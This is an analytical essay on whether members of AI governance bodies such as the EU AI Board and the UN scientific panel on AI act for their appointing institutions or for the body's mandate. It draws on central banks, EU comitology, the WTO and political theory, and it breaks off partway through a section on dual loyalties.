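# Do appointees on multi-stakeholder AI governance bodies serve their appointers or the mandate?

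## What these bodies are and what their members owe

Multi-stakeholder AI governance bodies are boards, committees and panels that advise on artificial intelligence or help to govern it. Their members come from governments, companies, universities, standards organisations and civil society groups. For example, the European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each EU country, and helps to coordinate how those countries apply the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed forty experts to a scientific panel that assesses the technology's opportunities and risks every year. In both cases an institution appoints each member, but the body's founders set its mandate, which may conflict with the appointing institution's interests and force the member to serve one or the other.

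A *composite body* is a board, committee or panel whose members are nominated or supplied by several institutions. The term covers bodies of government representatives as well as mixed ones, because members face the same problem on both. The body's *mandate* is the purpose and tasks in its founding text. Some mandates are precise, such as the requirement in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* that the European Central Bank (ECB) and its national counterparts put price stability first. Others are more open to interpretation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports on AI, and two honest members could differ considerably about what belongs in such a report.

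### Five powers over a member

A member's "appointer" is often several institutions, because five separate powers can be divided among them: to nominate (put a name forward), to appoint (formally fill the seat), to pay, to instruct and to remove.

The ECB's Executive Board, the six people who run the bank day to day, is probably the best example of the five being separated. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, recommends a candidate after consulting the European Parliament and the bank's own Governing Council. The European Council, where heads of state or government sit, makes the appointment. The Governing Council then sets the salary and pension, on a proposal from a committee of three people appointed by it and three by the Council of the EU. Executive Board members have no vote on this.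 Nobody may instruct a member. Only the Court of Justice can remove one, and only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board applies to it. The term lasts eight years and is not renewable, so a prime minister who regrets an appointment has very little leverage beyond the member's hope of a later post.

The governors of the national central banks sit with the Executive Board on the Governing Council, where the governors hold fifteen votes and the Board holds six. The governors' position is a bit weaker than that of the Board members. National law determines how each governor is appointed. The Statute guarantees a term of at least five years. A governor can be removed early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and can challenge the removal before the Court of Justice. But the Statute doesn't ban a second term, so a governor who wants one has a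 reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

The AI bodies look different when one sets out the same five powers.

| Power | ECB Executive Board | EU AI Board | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | Council of the EU | The member state | Open call, with states free to put names forward; the Secretary-General recommends a list |
| Appoint | European Council | The member state | General Assembly |
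| Pay | The ECB, on terms the Governing Council fixes | No rule in the founding article | No rule in the founding resolution |
| Instruct | Nobody | No rule in the founding article | No explicit rule |
| Remove | Court of Justice | No rule in the founding article | No rule in the founding resolution |

When no rule assigns a power, it tends to stay with whoever already held it. A member of the AI Board must have the relevant "competences and powers" at home, which in practice suggests a serving official, whose superior already pays them, gives them orders and can move them to other work. So one government may well hold all five powers over its member of the AI Board.

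The UN panel is a harder case. Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, said three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before his list went to the General Assembly, so no single government chose anyone. But according to Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, the members come from universities, the private sector, civil society, governments and international organisations, and presumably most of them keep their jobs. A member's livelihood may therefore depend most on an institution that had no part in the appointment. The General Assembly took some account of this by requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term and allowing no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

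### Delegates and trustees

The dilemma is much older than any of these bodies. In November 1774, Bristol elected two members to the British House of Commons. One of them, Henry Cruger, spoke in favour of letting voters give their members binding instructions. The other, Edmund Burke, told the same voters in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that he would not accept such instructions. He agreed that constituents' wishes deserve "great weight" and that a member should always put their interest ahead of his own, but he refused to give up his own judgement.

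Burke's main argument was that a legislature should hear arguments before it decides. If voters issue orders beforehand, the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who make it are "perhaps three hundred miles distant" from the people who hear the arguments. He also argued that Parliament was the assembly of one nation, not a "Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests", so even a correct view of Bristol's local advantage had to give way to the general good.

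Those two claims, about who judges and for whose benefit, are separable, since a member could rely entirely on his own judgement and use it to get the best possible deal for Bristol. Political theorists usually distinguish delegates from trustees by who judges. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, delegates follow the expressed preferences of their constituents, and trustees follow their own understanding of the best course. For composite bodies, the distinction must also cover who benefits, because an official who advances a ministry's interests without needing orders is not independent of the ministry in any useful sense. Here, a *delegate* is therefore a member who follows the wishes or interests of the appointer, and a *trustee* is a member who follows his or her own judgement of what the mandate requires.

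There is a decent case for delegates. James Madison warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", and the preferences of the people a member represents, who have to live with the results, are some protection against a member's poor judgement. Independence can also lose a member their seat. Burke went against Bristol's wishes, on Irish trade among other things, and by 1780 he had so little hope of winning there that he withdrew from the poll. Although the city had no power to instruct him, it could still remove him. Burke, the most famous trustee in the literature, then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

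Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) identifies the assumption behind Burke's position, that interests are objective and independent of anyone's opinion. Birmingham elected no members of its own, but in Burke's view Bristol's members could still represent it because both cities shared the trading interest. If interests are objective in this way, a member can know a city's interest better than its residents do. Otherwise, it is very hard to check a member's claim to have followed his judgement of their interest.

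Pitkin's advice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, was to keep both demands in force. Representatives should be free to act on their own understanding, and the people they represent should judge them on the reasons they give for disobeying. She never adequately explained how to identify an objective interest. Composite bodies are somewhat better off here, since everyone can check those reasons against a founding text. How much this helps depends on the text. A central banker who votes for higher inflation to please a finance minister is clearly in conflict with the mandate, but a scientist who wants a softer paragraph on some AI risk may simply read the evidence that way.

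### Three legal wordings

Lawyers have several ways of writing down what a member owes, and three of them turn up repeatedly.

The wording for the AI Board is the plainest. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 65* of the AI Act, the Board has "one representative per Member State", whom the state designates for three years, renewable once. The word "representative" suggests a delegate, since a representative speaks for somebody. The article also requires the Board to be organised so as to "safeguard the objectivity and impartiality of its activities". But that duty applies to the Board as a whole, so partisan members could arguably meet it together if their partisanship balanced out.

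The forty members of the UN panel are "serving in their personal capacity". This phrase is used for people who speak for themselves and take no instructions, but the resolution does not separately ban instructions or commit governments not to give them. The UN's *FAQ* adds that the panel does not represent any country or group of countries, and that its findings do not need the UN's approval.

The ECB's wording is much stricter. Article 130 of the treaty forbids members of the bank's decision-making bodies to "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, any government or anyone else. Governments and EU institutions, in turn, undertake "not to seek to influence the members". Of the three texts, only this one also puts a duty on those who might give instructions. Even so, the governors do not always sit as equals with a common purpose. On questions such as the bank's capital and how its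 profits are shared, their votes are weighted by their national banks' shares, and the Executive Board's votes have no weight.

Drafters also combine these wordings. The AI Act's scientific panel advises the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page, the panel's experts may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", which is nearly the same as the central bankers' clause. The Commission's implementing rules, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), also require experts to act in a personal capacity and bar them from jobs or contracts with AI providers that could affect their independence.

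Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the two international organisations that issue many of the world's technical standards, experts appointed by national standards bodies act "in a personal capacity". The same clause recommends that they keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them and tell it early about the opinions in the group. An expert who follows this recommendation is formally free of instructions but talks regularly with people who may want to give them.

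The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) divide the members of its advisory groups into types. Type A members sit in a personal capacity and must act "independently and in the public interest", whereas Type B members represent an interest that several stakeholders share. If officials find that a candidate for a Type A seat has a conflict of interest, they may reject them, restrict their role, or appoint them as Type B instead. That last option is honest and probably sensible, but it means that the legal category of a seat is a poor guide to its holder's views.

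### What counts as serving the appointer

To serve the appointer is to depart from one's own reading of the mandate because of the appointer's wishes or interests. Agreement with the appointer is not enough. Suppose the Dutch representative on the AI Board argues for a lenient reading of some obligation, and it turns out that the Dutch government wanted exactly that. There are four routes by which they could have come to agree:

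- **Instruction.** The ministry told the representative what to argue.
- **Incentive.** Nobody said anything, but the term is renewable and the representative would like to be promoted.
- **Selection.** The ministry chose someone who already favoured lenient readings.
- **Shared information or outlook.** The representative has talked to the same firms and read the same reports as the ministry, and would have reached the same view whoever had made the appointment.

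On this definition, representatives serve their appointer only if pressure, such as an instruction or incentive, leads them to read the mandate differently than they otherwise would have. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist whose work the Stanford entry also covers, draws a related distinction for elected politicians. In her sanction model, voters monitor a representative whose interests differ from theirs and reward or punish accordingly. In her selection model, voters find someone who already has his or her own reasons to do what they want.

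The definition is arguably too lenient on appointers, because a government that fills its seats with people who sincerely share its views gets what it wants without any of them betraying the mandate. I think that is a fair complaint about the body and a good reason to care about who chooses its members, but it calls for a different remedy, since a ban on instructions has no effect on members who need none. Open disagreement with the appointer doesn't prove that a member is a trustee either, because the member may be pleasing an employer instead. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what the member would have done otherwise, such as how they act once they can no longer be reappointed.

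### Why older bodies come into it

There is hardly any such evidence yet for the AI bodies. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026, and its members' terms run until February 2029. The European Commission announced the sixty members of the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and gives them renewable 24-month terms. That panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models. But nobody on either panel has finished a term, one of the moments when pressure ought to show.

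Three older kinds of body have much longer records than AI governance bodies. One example is the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area. Because economic conditions differ between countries, researchers can ask whether a governor's position on rates follows conditions at home. The council's meetings are confidential, so researchers often rely on indirect evidence.

Comitology committees are groups of national officials who vote on the Commission's draft implementing rules, the detailed measures that put EU laws into effect. The European Union adopted the current regulation on these committees in 2011 so that member states could control how the Commission uses its power to make these rules. An official who voices the home government's view may therefore be serving the committee's purpose.

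Standards working groups bring together experts from national standards bodies to draft technical texts by consensus. The national bodies later vote on the drafts, so each appointer has a say regardless of what its expert did in the group.

None of these is a perfect match. The AI Board, with its state representatives, is closest to the comitology committees. The two scientific panels are closer to the working groups, where experts also sit in a personal capacity, though the panels write assessments and advice rather than standards. The ECB differs most, because its decisions affect borrowing costs across a continent, and governments have far more reason to pressure its members than to pressure the people who write a yearly report. Its members also have much better protection than anyone on an AI panel, so a finding about central bankers could overstate or understate how far AI panel members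 serve their appointers.

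## The view that appointees act for their appointers

The simplest answer is that members act for whoever appointed them. People who hold this view usually rely on principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as that of employer and employee. A principal gives a task to an agent, who often knows more about it and may want something different. The principal therefore expects the agent to stray from the task, and spends time and money on preventing it.

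In *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a book on international organisations, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a "conditional grant of authority" that the principal can revoke. They call an agent's unwanted independent action *slack*, and divide it into *shirking*, where the agent makes too little effort, and *slippage*, where the agent moves policy towards his or her own preferences. On a committee, an official who skips the reading before a meeting is shirking. An official who, after years among fellow specialists, argues for what those specialists want rather than what the ministry wants is an example of slippage.

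Governments accept this risk because they gain from delegating. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, lists four things an agent can do for them: check whether each government keeps its promises, fill gaps a treaty's drafters could not foresee, write rules that are too complex for ministers or that need a credibly independent author, and control which proposals come to a vote.

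### The controls on a single seat

If the Dutch ministry wants a lenient reading of some obligation on AI developers, what can it do to make sure its representative on the AI Board argues for one?

The ministry can choose its appointee carefully by reading what the candidates have written, talking to their former colleagues and interviewing them about the obligation in question. Governments have done this for much more prestigious posts, such as seats on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a seven-member tribunal that hears appeals in trade disputes. Elsig and Pollack (2011), in *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process*, found that governments put candidates through "a rigorous screening process" on the issues they cared about. In the earliest rounds, governments mostly wanted a member from their own country and otherwise looked for long legal and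 policy experience. They took far more interest in candidates' opinions after the tribunal had made controversial rulings against them. If AI bodies follow the same course, their first members will be a poor guide to later ones, because governments have not yet learned how much a member's decisions can affect them.

Before each meeting, the ministry can also set limits on what the representative may agree to without consulting it. Pollack points out that such limits reduce the principal's flexibility. If the Commission presents a revised text at the meeting, a representative under strict orders can only repeat the old position, and probably loses any influence over the new text.

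Afterwards, the ministry can check what happened. Political scientists distinguish *police patrols*, in which the principal systematically reads documents and watches the agent, from *fire alarms*, in which the principal waits for somebody to complain. Brandsma (2007) explains in *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making* that a patrol gives continuous control but takes a lot of time, while an alarm takes the principal little effort because others do the watching. For the Dutch ministry, a patrol might be a written report after every meeting, and an alarm might be a call from a Dutch AI company that has just read the Board's latest opinion.

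The state can renew a Board member's three-year term once, so during the first term the representative has a reason to please the ministry. In the second term, only the ordinary reasons of a career at home remain. Elsig and Pollack call their evidence that governments use reappointment as leverage "anecdotal", but a few years later, in 2016, the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, over rulings in cases he had heard, and his colleagues presumably noticed. Elsig, Pollack and Shaffer (2016) wrote in *What's at Stake with the Appellate Body Reappointment Controversy* that both Chang's own fate and the independence of international judges, in the WTO and beyond, were at stake.

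Finally, the ministry may be able to recall its representative mid-term, since the Board's founding article has no rule on removal. Hawkins and colleagues count someone as a principal only if they can both grant authority and take it back. By that test, the Dutch government probably is a principal of its AI Board member. The European Council isn't a principal of the ECB's Executive Board, because it can't dismiss the members it appoints. A university that employs a member of the UN's scientific panel isn't a principal either, because it never granted the seat. It is a third party, though it may still try hard to influence the member. So the theory fits some seats much better than others, and a seat on the AI Board is close to the best fit.

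The number of principals also matters. Punishing an agent takes a positive decision, as Pollack notes, and an agent with several principals can exploit their disagreements to avoid punishment. A single ministry can recall an official on its own, but the 193 members of the UN General Assembly would have to act together against a panel member, and each has a reason to leave the monitoring to the others.

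### States, firms and the committees they fill

Pollack used the same theory to explain the comitology committees. The Council of the EU set up the first of them in the early 1960s as a check on the Commission. The strength of the check depended on the voting procedure. Under the *management procedure* that applied when Pollack was writing, the Commission could adopt its draft unless a qualified majority (a majority weighted by country) voted against it. Under the *regulatory procedure*, it could adopt the draft only if a qualified majority voted in favour, and otherwise had to send it to the Council. Brandsma cites Pollack's 2003 study for the point that the regulatory procedure gave states the most control.

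Governments often insisted on the stricter committee procedures, even for single-market laws where they had committed themselves to advisory committees, and the European Parliament often fought them over it. Neither would have had much reason to care which procedure applied if the committees were only a place for experts to pool what they know. Pollack found similar caution in the Treaty of Amsterdam, where governments gave the Commission a role in asylum and immigration policy. He described the Commission as "on trial" for the first five years, when it had to share the right to propose laws with national governments, which kept their vetoes.

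This argument doesn't directly address what individual members do, though. In Pollack's account, the Commission is the agent and the committee is the means of controlling it. That control works only if each official on the committee passes on what their government wants. The officials are therefore agents too, and any doubt about whether a ministry controls its own official is also a doubt about whether the committee controls the Commission. Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009) contrast the control account with a rival view of the same committees, in which experts deliberate and good arguments matter more than economic interests.

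In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Büthe and Mattli extend this view beyond governments. They studied the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules govern company accounts in more than a hundred countries, along with ISO and its sister organisation IEC, which together issue 85 percent of international product standards. These organisations keep few records, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms and carried out over two hundred interviews. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), describes standard-setting as a political process in which "the politics are conducted in technical language". A product standard can decide which firms get into a market.

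States play little part in contests over standards, and a country's economic power doesn't decide the outcome. According to Büthe and Mattli, influence goes to countries whose firms learn of a planned standard early and then agree on a common position. American institutions do this well in finance and European ones do it well in manufactured goods, so American interests tend to win on accounting rules and European interests on product standards.

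Büthe and Mattli's findings widen the delegate view, since the appointer may be speaking for an industry rather than a state. They also add the condition that experts can't serve the home side until it has decided what it wants. But the findings are about whose interests prevail, and a country could win with experts who sincerely believed in the technical solution they had used throughout their careers.

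### Testing the premises

The argument for the delegate view goes roughly like this:

1. Appointers care about what the body decides.
2. Appointers can choose members, and can reward or punish them later.
3. Members know this.
4. So members' positions track their appointers' interests.

Appointers clearly care about some decisions. Many technical decisions also have political consequences, although people usually doubt that appointers care about them. Brandsma gives the example of a list of protected natural areas, which can stop a port or an airport from expanding. Similarly, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a certain amount of computing power, and this technical threshold determines which companies face extra duties.

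Still, a government can care about a subject without having a position on every agenda item, and Brandsma accepts that a member's superiors may never have formed one. In the research he reviews, France and Denmark try to agree on a national position for every EU issue, while Germany and Spain coordinate more loosely. The first premise is therefore true of some items and some appointers, but not necessarily of a whole body.

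Appointers have real power to choose members almost everywhere, but governments don't always use it to gain control. Buess (2015) studied how governments select their representatives on the management boards of EU agencies, which could in principle be a tool of member-state control. The study found that the boards were rather supranational and technocratic, contrary to their formal design.

Rewards and punishments vary with the rules, but appointees who are formally free can still face a lot of pressure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but little real autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. So a clause that forbids instructions, like the one for the AI Act's scientific panel, doesn't by itself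 show that the second premise fails.

Members surely know who appointed them, but the third premise also depends on whether they expect the appointer to notice what they do and whether they mind the consequences. An official two years from retirement may not mind them. Brandsma quotes an observation that experts "tend to play solo", because being an expert is part of how they see themselves, and are reluctant to take instructions from home. So the argument needs an extra premise, that members want something the appointer can give or withhold. Hawkins and colleagues say principal-agent theory is as compatible with altruistic agents as with selfish ones, but it is much harder to win an altruist's loyalty by offering a second term.

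### Closed meetings and careful choices

The main objection is that appointers often don't know what their members do. Comitology meetings are confidential. An official may have to write a report after every trip to Brussels, but it's possible that nobody reads it or knows enough to assess it. Often the ministry sent that official because nobody else there understood the subject. Fire alarms help less than they might seem to, since a company can read the committee's opinion without learning who argued for what. Other people in the room could complain, but they may have agreed with what the official said.

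The rarity of open conflict doesn't settle the matter either. In 2005 comitology committees delivered 2,582 opinions, and the Commission referred only 11 matters to the Council. This may be because officials make their governments' wishes known early and the Commission adjusts. Brandsma reports that the Commission often postpones an item until every member state is content. But it may also be because the experts agree among themselves and their governments never find out.

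Defenders of the delegate view reply that an appointer doesn't need to monitor its appointee if it chooses the right person. Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication*, distinguish two problems with delegation, conflicting interests and missing information, and reject the common conclusion that these problems turn delegation into abdication. An appointer that can't observe the body's meetings can still reduce the conflict of interests by sending someone who already shares its goals.

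*A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008) makes the fullest case for this view. If a like-minded candidate also has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, the principal can put most of its effort into selection and relatively little into monitoring. Mansbridge argues that this approach is efficient when future decisions are unpredictable and agents are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. These conditions fit a closed committee on AI rather well.

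The reply explains why members would agree with an appointer who never checks on them. But it drops the claim that pressure produces the agreement, and so the claim that members serve their appointers in the sense used here. The reply also assumes that appointers have a choice of candidates. A large government might be able to pick a like-minded official from ten who understand how to test AI models. A small government may have only one official with that knowledge, and has to send that person whatever he or she thinks. In practice few appointers will rely on selection alone, and Mansbridge holds that the two motives, shared goals and fear of sanctions, are always mixed.

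### What the delegate view predicts

Pollack (2007), in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, objects to any sharp division between agents and trustees, because discretion comes in degrees. The delegate view is more plausible, and easier to test, if one reads it that way too. Members should be closer to their appointers where the controls are stronger. In particular, one would expect to find that:

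- Members with different appointers disagree along the lines of their appointers' interests, even when they have read the same evidence.
- A new member takes much the same positions as the previous member from the same appointer.
- When a government changes, its member's positions change too. This happens at once if the ministry gives instructions, and only with the next appointment if it relies on selection.
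- Members stay closest to the appointer as reappointment approaches, and drift away in a final term.
- Agreement is strongest on decisions that cost the appointer money or votes, and weakest where the appointer has no position.
- Agreement is closer when the appointer can see individual votes than when meetings are secret.

If appointers rely on selection alone, it should make little difference whether reappointment is near or meetings are secret, because members would hold the same views anyway. These two predictions are therefore the most useful for telling selection from pressure.

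That appointers rarely punish members is weak evidence against the delegate view, because members who expect to lose their seats for defying their appointers will mostly not defy them, leaving few to dismiss. Much stronger evidence would be cases of members who openly oppose their appointers on matters the appointers care about, while still eligible for another term, and are then reappointed.

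## The view that appointees come to serve the mandate

Appointers sometimes want members they cannot control, contrary to what the delegate view assumes, because nobody would believe a body they could steer. Suppose a government promises low inflation. Employers and unions know that it would gain from cheaper borrowing just before an election, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation goes up even if the ministers meant to keep their promise. The promise becomes believable once a central bank sets interest rates and the ministers cannot give it orders.

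### Giving power away on purpose

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguished delegating to gain credibility from ordinary delegation, and the political scientist Karen Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, used the distinction to explain how international courts behave. In Alter's summary, governments often delegate to save time and effort, and then they want a faithful agent and rules that keep them in control. When they delegate to gain credibility, they do best to choose someone whose values visibly differ from their own, make that person highly independent and not interfere. Majone reasoned that an agent who had to follow a politician's directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment".

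The legal model is the fiduciary, someone who must use a power for another person's benefit, like the trustee of a child's inheritance. Majone wanted this principle at the centre of the rules for unelected bodies. He also worried that the European Commission was losing credibility as it became more political, and in Majone (2000) he recommended giving more power to independent European agencies.

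Alter calls appointees trustees if the appointers chose them for their personal or professional reputation, gave them authority to decide by their own judgement or professional criteria, and empowered them to act for a third party, the beneficiary. Judges on international courts meet all three conditions. But the term describes a kind of job rather than how someone does it, so a judge could be a trustee and still rule the way the home government would like.

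By these conditions, the UN's scientific panel on AI is closer to a court than the EU's AI Board is. A panel report on the dangers of one company's model would persuade few people if its writers took orders from a rival company's home government. The Board's members, in contrast, are there to represent their states.

Alter argues that trustees may resist pressure to protect their own authority, which they bring to the job as respected judges or experts and would lose by visibly giving in. Some would therefore rather accept a punishment, even if they aren't unusually brave. Threats of punishment are often weak, because an angry government has to convince the other appointers that the trustee overstepped, so governments mostly argue with trustees instead of threatening them. Alter supports this with two cases in which international courts acted against the wishes of powerful states despite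 clear threats of sanctions.

Defenders of the delegate view could reply that most judges never provoke a threat because they censor themselves. Alter objects that no evidence could refute this claim. Scholars have used principal-agent theory to argue both that the EU's Court of Justice is under control, because its judges need reappointment after fairly short terms, and that it is fairly autonomous, because governments need unanimity to change European rules.

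Alter accepts that governments can influence trustees through appointments and, in extreme cases, abolish the office. She thought abolition unattractive for international bodies, partly because it requires states to act together. But the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body on its own. It blocked all new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 the tribunal had too few members to hear a new appeal.

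There is also some evidence against Majone's argument. Fabio Franchino (2002) tested it on 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that constraints on the Commission were generally associated more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. This is surprising because one would expect lawmakers to leave a trustee alone, though they can tell a trustee which procedure to follow without telling it what to decide.

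### Members who must give reasons

Credibility explains why an appointer might want a trustee, but not how an official who arrives with a government's instructions could become one. The best-known answer is in a 1997 article by Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, which Weiler and Kocjan (2004) reprint in *European Community System*. Joerges and Neyer studied the EU's food committees, chiefly the Standing Committee on Foodstuffs, a comitology committee of national officials. They conducted 45 interviews, sent out about 100 questionnaires and read hundreds of documents.

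On that committee, a delegation that objects to a draft has to explain itself in terms the others accept, which usually means scientific evidence. The EU's Court of Justice encouraged this by requiring governments that defended national food rules on health grounds to rely on research. The same people may meet for years, often in the Council's working groups too, and learn about one another's difficulties in applying the rules at home. According to Joerges and Neyer, delegates "slowly move" from representing the national interest to taking part in a shared discussion among administrations.

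They also found that delegates can influence their governments. A delegate who knows the subject can shape the government's position or bypass the ministry. Of the 14 delegates whose answers they tabulated, some never consulted their own government and others did so only if a proposal had changed substantially. Part of the explanation is that the Commission's tight timetables left delegates little time to consult anyone, which weakens the support for the deliberation view.

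Joerges and Neyer call the ideal behind the committees *deliberative supranationalism*. "Supranational" law binds states from above, and "deliberative" means that people decide by giving reasons instead of trading votes. They begin with a flaw in national democracy. A parliament answers to its own voters, but its decisions also affect foreigners, who have no say. If France bans a food additive, Danish manufacturers lose sales, and no Danish voter can remove the French minister. European law can correct this without creating a European state, by requiring each government to consider people abroad and justify the burdens it puts on them. Officials do this day to day in the committees, so a delegate who presses a purely national advantage ignores the committee's purpose.

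But officials who want something for their own industry can learn to use shared norms and arguments strategically to get it. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig calls this *rhetorical action*. Checkel (2013) recounts in *International Institutions and Global Governance* that Schimmelfennig used the idea to explain how states with selfish preferences came to offer formerly communist countries membership of the EU and NATO.

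The food study gives this objection some support. Three of the eleven national delegations in its table described economic considerations as "not explicit", which doesn't mean they were absent. Joerges and Neyer also concede that powerful states set the terms of the discussion. A country with a large food industry can get scientific studies from it, while a country without one may have no acceptable evidence to offer and so stay silent. A discussion based on evidence can therefore still favour powerful states.

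They reply that nobody can measure the weight of an argument against the interest it furthers. In their view, the rules are what matter, and members' motives become "irrelevant" where the rules favour reasoned problem-solving. That is a reasonable defence of the committee, but it can't settle whether a member serves the appointer, which depends on why the member took the position.

Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, gives a more useful reply by proposing ways to tell conviction from clever bargaining. One is to look for members who drop a demand after failing to convince the others, even though they could have vetoed the decision. Another is to look for members who follow informal rules they could break without punishment, for example by seeking consensus when they already have the votes. A shrewd bargainer might do either once or twice to earn a favour, but repeated sacrifices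 with nothing in return would be much harder to explain that way.

Deliberation also seems to work better when the stakes are modest. During the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, the EU's committees had to deal with costs that fell very unevenly across countries. *The Perils of committee governance* (2006) attributes the EU's mismanagement of the crisis mainly to member states' parochial interests, since the costs were too large for individual concessions. An AI Board opinion that threatened one country's only large AI company would probably resemble the BSE case more than the foodstuffs committee's routine work.

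### Playing a role and believing in it

Contact with colleagues may change what members want, as well as how they argue. Political scientists call this *socialisation*. Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) defines it as "inducting actors into the norms and rules of a given community" and considers three mechanisms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

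A Dutch official might join the AI Board with a brief to keep obligations on developers light. At first the official takes other countries' problems seriously to stay on good terms with them, which is strategic calculation. After a year the official may do so without thinking about the benefits, having learned how a Board member behaves, which is role playing. Normative suasion goes further, as colleagues persuade the official that every country should apply the Act in the same way.

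Checkel's framework distinguishes learning a role from adopting its values. An official who has only learned the role can stop playing it on returning from Brussels to The Hague and act as a loyal ministry official again, while one who has adopted the values would argue for the common reading inside the ministry too. So a member who is only playing a role might serve the mandate in ordinary meetings and still obey the ministry as soon as it insisted.

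Socialisation presumably needs a lot of contact. Lewis studied COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors and their deputies that prepares EU ministers' meetings. Its members meet every week, deal with many issues and are somewhat insulated from politics at home, conditions that Lewis considers necessary for socialisation. Germany's ambassador in the 1990s, Dietrich von Kyaw, joked that people at home called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative). Few members of an AI panel will spend that much time together.

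Professional norms don't depend on such contact, since a judge or scientist has usually learned them before joining the body. These norms could make a member independent from the first meeting.

Another difficulty is that a committee's norms are not the same as its mandate. COREPER's members feel a duty to find solutions, and they disapprove of colleagues who push for a vote. On a scientific panel, the same habits could lead someone to drop a sound objection to keep the peace. That member would be independent of the appointer but would be serving colleagues rather than the mandate.

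People who attend often may also have been keener from the start. An official who likes working with foreign colleagues is more likely to volunteer for Brussels, and a ministry is more likely to send one. *Re-Socializing Civil Servants* (Trondal, 2004) partly gets around this problem by comparing Danish and Swedish officials. Denmark joined the European Community in 1973 and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, so the Danes generally had longer experience for reasons unrelated to their enthusiasm. Length of participation made no difference, which counts against the theory. Intensity of participation did have an effect, but keen officials and their ministries can choose how intensively they take part.

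A convincing reply would require evidence about the same people before they joined and several years afterwards. The basic claim, as Checkel (2001) describes it in *Taking Deliberation Seriously*, is that people may leave an interaction different from how they entered it, and a survey at the end can't establish such a change.

Advocates of the trustee view can accept part of the objection. If officials who are already keen on the mandate tend to get the seats, the body still has members who care about it, but because of selection rather than the committee's influence. This weakens the theory that committees socialise their members, but it matters much less to the question of whether members serve the mandate.

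### What the trustee view predicts

If contact and deliberation turn delegates into trustees, members' positions should move further from their appointers' the longer they serve. Under the delegate view, this should happen mainly in a final term. Under the trustee view, members should start to drift in their first term, and those who meet most often should drift furthest. When a member leaves, the replacement should start close to the appointer and then drift too. In Alter's version of the trustee view, someone with strong professional norms should be independent from the start and needn't drift at all.

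A widening gap between appointees and their appointers doesn't by itself show that the appointees have come to serve the mandate, because the appointers' views may have changed. If an election brings in a government with new views on AI, the country's existing representative can end up disagreeing with it without changing position. Researchers therefore have to compare members' positions with their own earlier ones.

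The trustee view also predicts that some members will oppose their appointers even when they lose something by it, such as a second term or a promotion. An academic loses little if the gain in standing among colleagues outweighs the loss of standing with the government, but an official who expects to return to the ministry loses much more.

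## The view that members hold two loyalties, and that some are meant to

An official can feel attached to both a ministry and a committee, and may rarely have to choose between them. On some bodies, speaking for a particular group is the job. A patients' representative on a health fund would hardly serve the fund better by no longer speaking for patients. Surveys are needed to find out whether members hold two loyalties, but whether a seat calls for two depends on why the founders created it.

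### The job that fills the week

The Norwegian political scientists Morten Egeberg and Jarle Trondal argue that people add new loyalties without giving up old ones. They reason that attention is limited, so the organisation people work for largely determines what they read, whom they talk to and which problems they see as theirs. Trondal (2006), in *An Institutional Perspective on Representation*, takes from Egeberg the "logic of primacy", which holds that a person's main affiliation shapes how they see their role much more than any secondary one. A part-time seat can still add a loyalty. Trondal (2002), in *Why Europeanisation Happens*, rejected the older idea, associated with the political scientist Ernst Haas, that a new European loyalty would push out the national one.

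The theory predicts that people on the same body will behave differently. Members of the ECB's Executive Board work at the bank full-time, so they should think mainly about the euro area as a whole. National governors spend most of the month running their own central banks, so they should keep more of their national outlook. A Dutch official who visits Brussels for a few AI Board meetings a year should gain some sympathy for the Board but still think mainly as a Dutch official. A professor on the UN's scientific panel should be more loyal to the university than to the panel.

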